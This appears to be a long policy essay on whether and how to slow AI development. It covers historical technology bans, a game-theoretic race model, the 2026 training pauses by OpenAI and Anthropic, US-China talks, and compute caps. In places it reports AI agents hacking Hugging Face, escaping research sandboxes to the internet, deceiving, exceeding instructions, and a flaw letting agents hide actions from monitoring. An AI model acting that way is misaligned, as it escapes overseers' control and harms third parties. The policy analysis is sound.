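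The rules on recombinant DNA followed a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined genes from different organisms. People often cite the conference as a model for AI. But the biologists mostly had academic careers at stake, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, wasn't founded until the following year. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

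The Soviet Union showed how badly an agreement can fail when nobody can check compliance. It helped to sponsor the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. The deception was hard to detect because, from outside, a factory growing bacteria for a weapon looks much like one growing them for a vaccine. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

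Violations of the ozone treaty were easier to catch. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, which anyone with the right instruments could detect in the air, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. By then manufacturers had good substitutes, so enforcing the ban cost China little.

Grace uses a longer list, which includes human cloning and geoengineering, to argue that restraint is ordinary. One of her examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. She concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than most people assume. She also thinks people treat any pressure to build AI as irresistible and dismiss any delay that isn't permanent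 as worthless.

Her examples show that people often give up valuable technologies, but few involve companies and governments competing as hard as AI developers do. For example, the United States faced no rival that was about to develop a strep vaccine first and use it to dominate the world. Sandberg thinks the bans on human cloning succeeded simply because few people wanted to clone anyone.

Critics of slowing down AI also argue that a slowdown would mostly affect American developers, especially the more careful ones, so reckless developers would get to dangerous AI first. Grace attributes this argument to the blogger Scott Alexander. Others worry that developers could keep accumulating chips during a pause and then use them all at once, which would leave people less time to learn from systems of intermediate ability. This objection is much weaker if the pause covers chips as well as training.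 Critics also argue that engineers learn what is wrong with a machine by building it. That is often true, though Enrico Fermi's team designed control rods for the first nuclear reactor before starting it up.

Miles Brundage, then head of policy research at OpenAI, agreed with many of the points in Grace's essay but objected that it groups very different actions together. Reducing investment in computing power would slow AI directly, while moving researchers into safety work might barely slow it. This distinction matters for historical comparisons, because Asilomar is a precedent for laboratory precautions but not much of one for a worldwide cap on computing power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a major effort at restraint but opposes giving up on technical safety research to pursue it.

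### Which features AI shares

None of the technology bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. According to him, bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can impose and enforce the ban. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong, or when many parties are involved.

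Training a frontier model is more like making a nuclear weapon than growing bacteria, because it takes enormous data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Many proposals for limiting AI therefore concentrate on computing power. Copying a finished model is more like copying encryption software, which the US government tried and failed to keep from spreading in the 1990s. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on ordinary storage devices, and nobody can recall them once they are public. People who want to restrain AI therefore have far more ways to do so before a model exists than after someone releases it.

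AI fails Sandberg's other two conditions. Demand is huge, and no single body can decide for every developer and government. Substitutes exist for only some uses. A company that wants a new antibiotic might do nearly as well with a narrow tool as with a general agent, but a company that wants to automate its whole office would not.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more doubtful about the nuclear comparison. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get round as enriched uranium, because the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the most advanced models within months. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy or on one country's lead. It is weaker against a limit that rival states also accept, since they could then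 inspect one another's data centres. It will become stronger if the cost of training a dangerous model keeps falling, because a small data centre is much easier to hide.

### Incentives and the direction of research

Economists have long argued that inventors respond to incentives. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when labour becomes expensive, firms look for inventions that save labour. Daron Acemoglu has developed models in which firms choose between lines of research based on expected profit. On this view, taxes, subsidies and liability rules change which technologies people invent as well as how much people use them.

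In some of these models a temporary policy has a permanent effect, because research builds on earlier research. Suppose developers can build an agent that is hard to monitor, worth $100 to a customer, or one that is easy to monitor, worth $80. Researchers work only on the more profitable design, and each year of work raises its value by 20%. If nobody intervenes, the easily monitored design never catches up. A 30% subsidy makes that design worth $104 to its developer, so researchers switch to it. After two years it is worth $115 without the subsidy, and the government can stop paying.

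Waiting makes this much more expensive. After two years without a subsidy, the design that is hard to monitor is worth $144. The government then needs a subsidy of more than 80% for four years. The economists' argument therefore supports Collingridge's warning about delay, though it gives more reason for hope if a government acts early.

People who expect fast progress can accept the whole theory and still doubt that it helps. If a developer profits most from automating its own research, a subsidy for safer products may hardly affect its plans. A policy that takes four years to work may also be too slow.

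### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to have far longer than four years. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They use the term to describe present AI, to forecast the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI.

Narayanan's (2026) forecast in *What will be left for us to work on?* depends on separating what AI can do from what it changes. He describes four stages: developers improve models, companies build products with them, some users adopt the products early, and organisations restructure to make full use of them. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun, even in software.

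His main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who replaced that engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains took about 40 years and came when owners put power wherever they needed it, laid out the factory around an assembly line, and trained workers for the new arrangement.

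Narayanan's team also recently measured how reliable AI agents are, including whether they succeed consistently at the same task and detect their own failures. Over about two years, the accuracy of models from three leading developers rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If reliability keeps improving this slowly, businesses will have good reason to keep people in charge of important work.

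On this view, much of the steering happens when people adopt AI. A hospital can reject an unreliable agent, and a regulator can require evidence before approving it, however capable frontier models become. Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They want measures such as better cyberdefences for schools and power grids and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They are wary of restricting what AI companies can release, because such rules burden people who have done no harm and may keep expanding as capabilities advance. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

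AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised software for predicting sepsis, but one survey found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. The users who matter most in the group's scenario are AI developers, governments and armed forces. A developer can start using a new model for research as soon as training ends, without having to satisfy an outside regulator or retrain staff.

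The group also disputes that learning from the real world has to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from experience, and future systems could do better.

This reply is persuasive about AI developers but less so about the rest of the economy. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan is still using an assistant, and her hospital could take many years to reorganise around agents. *AI is not normal technology* criticises the forecast more fairly when it argues that a gradual start doesn't show AI will keep developing like earlier technologies.

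Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could make his framework obsolete, but he doubts that it would automatically lead to superintelligence. An AI might build its own successor just by testing thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that worked. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. The argument about trials is strong for curing cancer but weaker for hacking, which doesn't require them.

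Slow adoption also gives little protection against misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson admires the "normal" essay and agrees with its account of jobs, but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. OpenAI's agents likewise hacked Hugging Face before any hospital or regulator had a chance to reject them.

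The two sides are closer on policy than their forecasts suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare if it is done well. They expect restrictions to gain a few months at most and want governments to use that time to strengthen defences. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer pause because it thinks a few months would not be enough to make superintelligence safe.

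## Competition between developers and between states

The third premise of the argument against steering is that competitive pressure prevents anyone from holding back. A developer that stops to make its models safer gives its rivals time to catch up, and a government that slows its own developers may help a foreign power. Game theory shows when this pressure would make everyone careless. The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how strong the pressure is in practice.

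### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions cost time, so each team's score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the first AI affects the outcome, so the other teams' precautions make no difference.

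A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is small, a team that skimps on safety can easily overtake a more capable one.

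Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

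*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, and *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, each team would win half the time if both took complete precautions, and there would be no disasters. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 60% of the time and succeed, meaning win without a disaster, 54% of the time. Both teams therefore have a reason to cut safety, and they undercut each other until both reach 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's chance of success from 25% to 24%. Half of all races then end in disaster, and each team succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% if both had taken complete precautions.

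Teams that know more take greater risks. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams gamble the most. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the next team:

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

again up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer than this, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Doubling the lead would double its safety.

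The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *μ* | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a larger *μ*, which means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and directing research towards approaches where cutting corners gains a team little.

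"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race in which the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for more openness, since AI developers publish benchmark scores and outsiders estimate how fast each company is progressing. But an auditor could avoid the problem by confirming that a rival was taking precautions without revealing how advanced its AI was.

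Nobody knows *μ* or *e* for real developers, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also treats all safety work as a delay, although some of it helps the team that does it. For instance, better security makes it harder for a rival to steal the team's AI system.

### Shared disasters, repeated races and inspections

In this model, a disaster harms every team equally, which makes the race worse because losing gives a team no protection. Suppose instead that a team kept half the value of success when its rival's AI caused a disaster. In the two-team example with no information, both teams would then raise their safety from 0.5 to 0.67.

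Teams become more careful if they think a disaster would be worse, so it matters a great deal whether they believe in the danger. Suppose a team values winning at 100, a rival's success at 50 and a disaster at 0, which makes *e* 0.5. If the team comes to value a disaster at −100, a rival's success is three-quarters of the way from disaster to victory, and *e* falls to 0.25. A leader that is 0.2 ahead would then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

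The model has only one race, whereas real developers release new AI models every few months. A developer that cuts corners can expect its rivals to do so next time. In the two-team example, a team that cuts corners against a fully careful rival can raise its chance of success from 50% to at most 54%. If the rival responds by abandoning precautions for good, both teams' chances fall to 25%. Cutting corners then leaves a team worse off overall if there is at least a 15% chance of another race after each one.

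This is encouraging only if the teams can see one another cheat and no single race is final. A developer that expects its next model to start runaway self-improvement has no later race to worry about. So the third premise is much more plausible if the second is also true.

Inspections can work even in a single race. Suppose both teams promise complete safety, and an inspector disqualifies any team it catches cheating. When *μ* is 1, catching slightly more than 8% of cheating would remove the temptation. If *μ* is 0.2, so that shortcuts matter far more than skill, the inspector would have to catch about 39%. An inspector of AI developers would need a way to see what happens inside them, which is one of the main problems in designing a treaty.

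### Who held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, for different lengths of time and in different circumstances.

| What the company did | How long | Stated reason | Known cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training by reward, as it announced in August | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that its Astra model was a very capable hacker | "Great cost and delays", by its own account | Very little |
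| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | Lost research time | Some of its internal systems |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Indefinitely | More deception than its predecessor, and a tendency to exceed its instructions | A missing product just before its developer conference | That the model didn't go on sale |
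| Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models in the summer | Several weeks | Claude had taken unauthorised actions in tests | About 150 product engineers moved, and work on new features stopped | Very little |
| Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment first | More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work | Perhaps a good deal, for evaluators inside the company |

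OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the August pause. After the two-week pause, OpenAI went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept its largest run on hold. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports why the company shelved its model. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) cover Anthropic's summer pause. Each team that Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining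 to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes the later delay.

Four of these five episodes followed an incident or a bad test result, which makes them weaker evidence against the premise. A company whose agents have just broken into another company's systems has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its rivals are doing. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence because nothing had forced the company to delay.

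It is hard to tell how much any of this cost. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the hack. The lost research time may have cost far more. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and this monitoring continues after the pause ends.

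Investors don't seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record. Shares in a newly listed company move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a six-week delay would ruin a developer.

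OpenAI's September pause probably improved safety more than its length suggests. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and The Tribune reports that they found flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

### Can anyone check?

Outsiders can't see whether a company has stopped training a model they have never heard of, though they can easily see that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved its computing power to the next stage of their training, which would make the "delay" part of a normal cycle. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would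 expose such a deception.

A whistleblower might well do so if the claim were an outright lie, but would be less likely to if the company had only a loose plan to start in November and the date would have slipped anyway. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the original schedule, records of how the company used its chips and some idea of what it would have done otherwise. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could perhaps check the schedule and the chip records.

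OpenAI has let outsiders review some of its safeguards. In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported that a pilot review had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Even with the outside review, OpenAI could still resume training on its own authority.

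### When one developer pauses alone

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's argument was about what would happen if one developer paused for safety while others continued.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gives a numerical example of this kind of reasoning. Suppose you think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if you build it first and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely, even though you think your own work carries a 20% risk of disaster.

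The race model supports that argument only under particular conditions. In the two-team example, a careless team might keep its safety at 0.5 whatever its rival does. If the rival raises its own safety from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 43%. If the rival goes to 1, the chance rises to about 44%, because the careless team wins more often and this slightly outweighs the benefit of the rival's extra safety.

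The result is very different if the other team reacts. A team needs fewer shortcuts to beat a slower opponent, so its best response to a rival committed to complete safety is to raise its own safety to 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the committed team succeeds in a third of races instead of a quarter. This suggests that a public, binding promise can be worth making even if the other team makes none.

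But the promise can also lower the team's own chance of success. When *μ* is 0.2, the team succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 5% if it had raced like everyone else, although the chance of disaster falls from 90% to 15%. A company with shareholders might not accept that trade-off. So the case for Anthropic's February decision depends on how its rivals would have reacted to the promise and how much speed they could gain by being careless. I know of no good evidence on either.

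Rivals didn't stop when one developer held back. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI also planned to reuse the shelved model's design for later versions, so it gave up a release more than a line of research. In early September, soon after Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, OpenAI was preparing to release the original Astra.

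Even so, Amodei wrote in late November that leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. Several weeks of restraint had apparently not left either company too far behind to compete. Nobody has tried a pause of six months or a year, which would be a much harder test.

### Asking governments to set the pace

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. That week, OpenAI argued instead that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules, rather than private companies alone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By the end of the summer, OpenAI had paused some of its own training. This was compatible with its earlier position, because a company can restrain itself in an emergency and still want a government to set rules that also bind its competitors.

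In July, 1,386 people from frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it doesn't ask for a pause. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, along with Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

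Some signatories added personal comments. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that nobody in the race was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

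The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the complaints that followed: companies wanted rules that would protect them from smaller competitors, the signatories were showing off their virtue, the signatories were naive about China, and the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The last complaint is partly right. Each company can stop its own work, and the pauses that followed showed that companies could do more alone than Gao's comment suggests. But no company can stop the others, and the statement was about the pace of frontier AI development across the industry.

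Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a more detailed proposal. As he summarises it in the sequel, companies should accept embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry should govern the pace of AI together, and the United States should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for others to do so.

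His November essay turns these ideas into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's experimental waiting period after training is a small step towards the speed limit.

A rich company may be able to afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, which could suggest a commercial motive for Amodei's proposals. But he also asks for things that Anthropic's shareholders might not want. He would let states go further than federal law in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies from liability just because they have complied with safety rules.

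### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can push safety standards down, but he thinks it can also push them up, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone chooses to work at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

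Suppose that in the race model each team regains half the speed it loses through precautions, because they attract better recruits and more customers. Each unit of safety then slows a team half as much, which has the same effect as doubling *μ*. In the two-team example with no information, both teams would choose complete safety.

It seems optimistic to expect such a large benefit from the precautions that set a developer back most. Publishing a safety method sets a developer back little and may attract good researchers, but recruits and customers seem much less likely to make up for half of a six-month delay.

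A leading company has more influence on the others, but Amodei concedes that by staying ahead it also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence is not worth the acceleration, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. He considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could still influence others from second place, which Amodei partly accepts. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice just to improve their chances at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down.

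Critics like Mowshowitz think the restraint of 2026 is far too small. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six weeks of the year completely would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic lost less than six full weeks of progress, since its smaller research projects continued.

### Washington and Beijing

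President Donald Trump has refused to make American developers slow down. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that people have to watch it and be careful. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, Trump said he was open to moderate safety regulations but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

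In the race model, that remark corresponds to an enmity close to 1. If Trump means it literally, he should expect both countries to take large risks, since each would consider the other's victory about as bad as a disaster.

Trump's administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

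Outside auditors could help solve the verification problem if the companies let them see enough. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can give up its commitments just when they become burdensome. The accord also doesn't bind developers that didn't sign it.

American politics may change before the accord has been tested much. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

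The United States and China, meanwhile, agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "AI Dialogue". Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and are expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

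ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and hoped it would prevent misunderstandings between them. Neither aim requires either country to slow down. An incident channel shares information about accidents rather than capabilities, so it should avoid the harm that openness causes in the race model.

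After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major operations. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The agreement has no published definition of a major operation, and nobody has explained how either side would check the other's weapons.

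Both countries also have military reasons to hand more over to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies. In September, the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### How much a lead is worth

Bessent argues that the United States must stay ahead because its own developers are its best defence against Chinese models. His claim that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" is wrong, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but his argument about defence doesn't depend on it. If hostile governments or criminals will have powerful hacking models in a year, American defenders have good reason to want better ones first.

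Amodei uses the same lead, which he puts at six to 12 months, to argue for slowing down, and Mowshowitz agrees that it leaves room for reasonable precautions. The race model supports their view, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without falling behind. If American developers were nine months ahead and all delayed by three months, they would still be six months ahead even if Chinese developers never slowed down, though they couldn't repeat this many times without losing their lead.

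American developers could hold back for much longer if their research has sped up more than China's. If they progressed twice as fast as Chinese developers, they could stop for three months out of every six and keep the same lead. But METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, not with Chinese developers, who may have sped up too. An American delay would also slow Chinese developers if they advance partly by copying American models.

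Chip controls could also make the lead last longer. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. The restrictions give American developers more time for precautions, but they may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to win the race, which would increase hostility. Amodei wants both chip controls and cooperation on safety, but it isn't obvious that China will keep cooperating while the United States restricts its access to chips.

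A lead also does little good if someone steals the model. Anthropic delayed its pre-training partly to make its model weights harder to steal, so the delay could protect the American lead better than six more weeks of progress would.

If an American developer is only a few weeks ahead of its nearest American rival and delays alone for three months, that rival will probably overtake it long before any Chinese company does, even if the United States has a secure lead over China. The United States can give up part of that lead only if its developers slow down together, and none of their voluntary pauses in 2026 required them to do so.

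## Ways to limit the speed of progress

For American developers to slow down together, someone has to impose the same rule on all of them, and inspectors have to be able to tell whether they follow it. Progress is hard to inspect, so most proposals limit its inputs. They would cap the compute used for a training run or for research as a whole, restrict who can buy chips, or make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

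The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why so many proposals target compute. Officials can measure it, for instance in operations per second, and only a few companies have much of it. Inspectors can also find out roughly where it is and how a company divides it between training models and running them. A new algorithm is much harder to regulate, since a researcher can memorize it and take it to another company.

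### Caps on training runs

The simplest limit forbids any training run above a fixed number of operations. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and a government could use the same number as its cap. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching that cap would take about 32,000 chips running for three months. A data centre that large is hard to hide, and an inspector can check the total a company reports by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run.

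The cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, after *t* years a run of *C* operations will achieve what takes *C* × *g*^*t* operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 FLOP is worth after two years, in today's terms | Years until 10^26 FLOP does what 10^28 does today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times as much | 4.2 |
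| 6 times | 36 times as much | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 256 times as much | 1.7 |

A regulator could lower the cap each year to compensate, but that would make inspections harder. With a 16-fold yearly gain, the cap would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years. About 120 chips could complete a run of that size in three months, and they would fit in an ordinary office building.

The cap might erode more slowly than this if the best new algorithms work mainly at large scale. If gains for small models were 1.5-fold a year, a rate Cunningham and colleagues discuss, a capped run would be worth only 2.25 times as much after two years. But a cap would give developers a strong reason to look for methods that work well within it.

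Developers could also get around the cap without better algorithms, by training several smaller models to work together or by letting a model use more compute on each answer. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, argues that knowing a model's total training FLOP, or how a developer splits its compute between training and use, wouldn't be enough to rule out covert development.

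### Limits on research computing

A cap on individual training runs would not restrict most of the experiments that use much of a developer's research compute. A limit on a company's total research compute would cover those experiments, and would also slow the discovery of algorithms that make a training cap less effective.

A limit on the chips a company uses for research could have several layers. A company with 100,000 chips, for example, could use the first 20,000 untaxed, pay a tax that rose with each of the next 20,000, and use no more than 40,000 in total. A separate cap on single training runs would stop it from using its whole allowance on one model. The tax would suit harms that grow gradually, such as job losses, because officials could raise it gradually too, while the cap on total chips would suit dangers that might appear suddenly.

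AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, proposes that AI companies be required to use minimum shares of their compute for purposes other than making models more capable. In its main example, at least 70% would go to serving outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap. Companies could still earn money from their existing models under either version.

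Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check that the customers were real. A company could still cheat by having an outside firm use its models to generate training data and sell it back. The proposal would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay for the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of any research they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

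A percentage limit also becomes looser as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute triples every year, 5% of its compute in two years will equal 45% of what it has today. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure capabilities and adjust the percentages, which could offset this growth if officials acted quickly enough.

The group thinks the ideal rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a monthly maximum. In the group's example, going at full speed from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of leading to takeover, which the rule might reduce to about 40%. With three companies, that would mean a monthly maximum of roughly 1% per company.

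The group acknowledges that this is an extraordinary amount of risk to permit. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Unlike a compute limit, a risk limit would reward companies for choosing safer methods. But risk estimates would be subjective and easier to manipulate than a count of chips. Companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

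### Chip controls

Export controls slow other countries' developers, which gives the leading country more room to slow its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's September essay backed restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wanted protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). In November he endorsed three American bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

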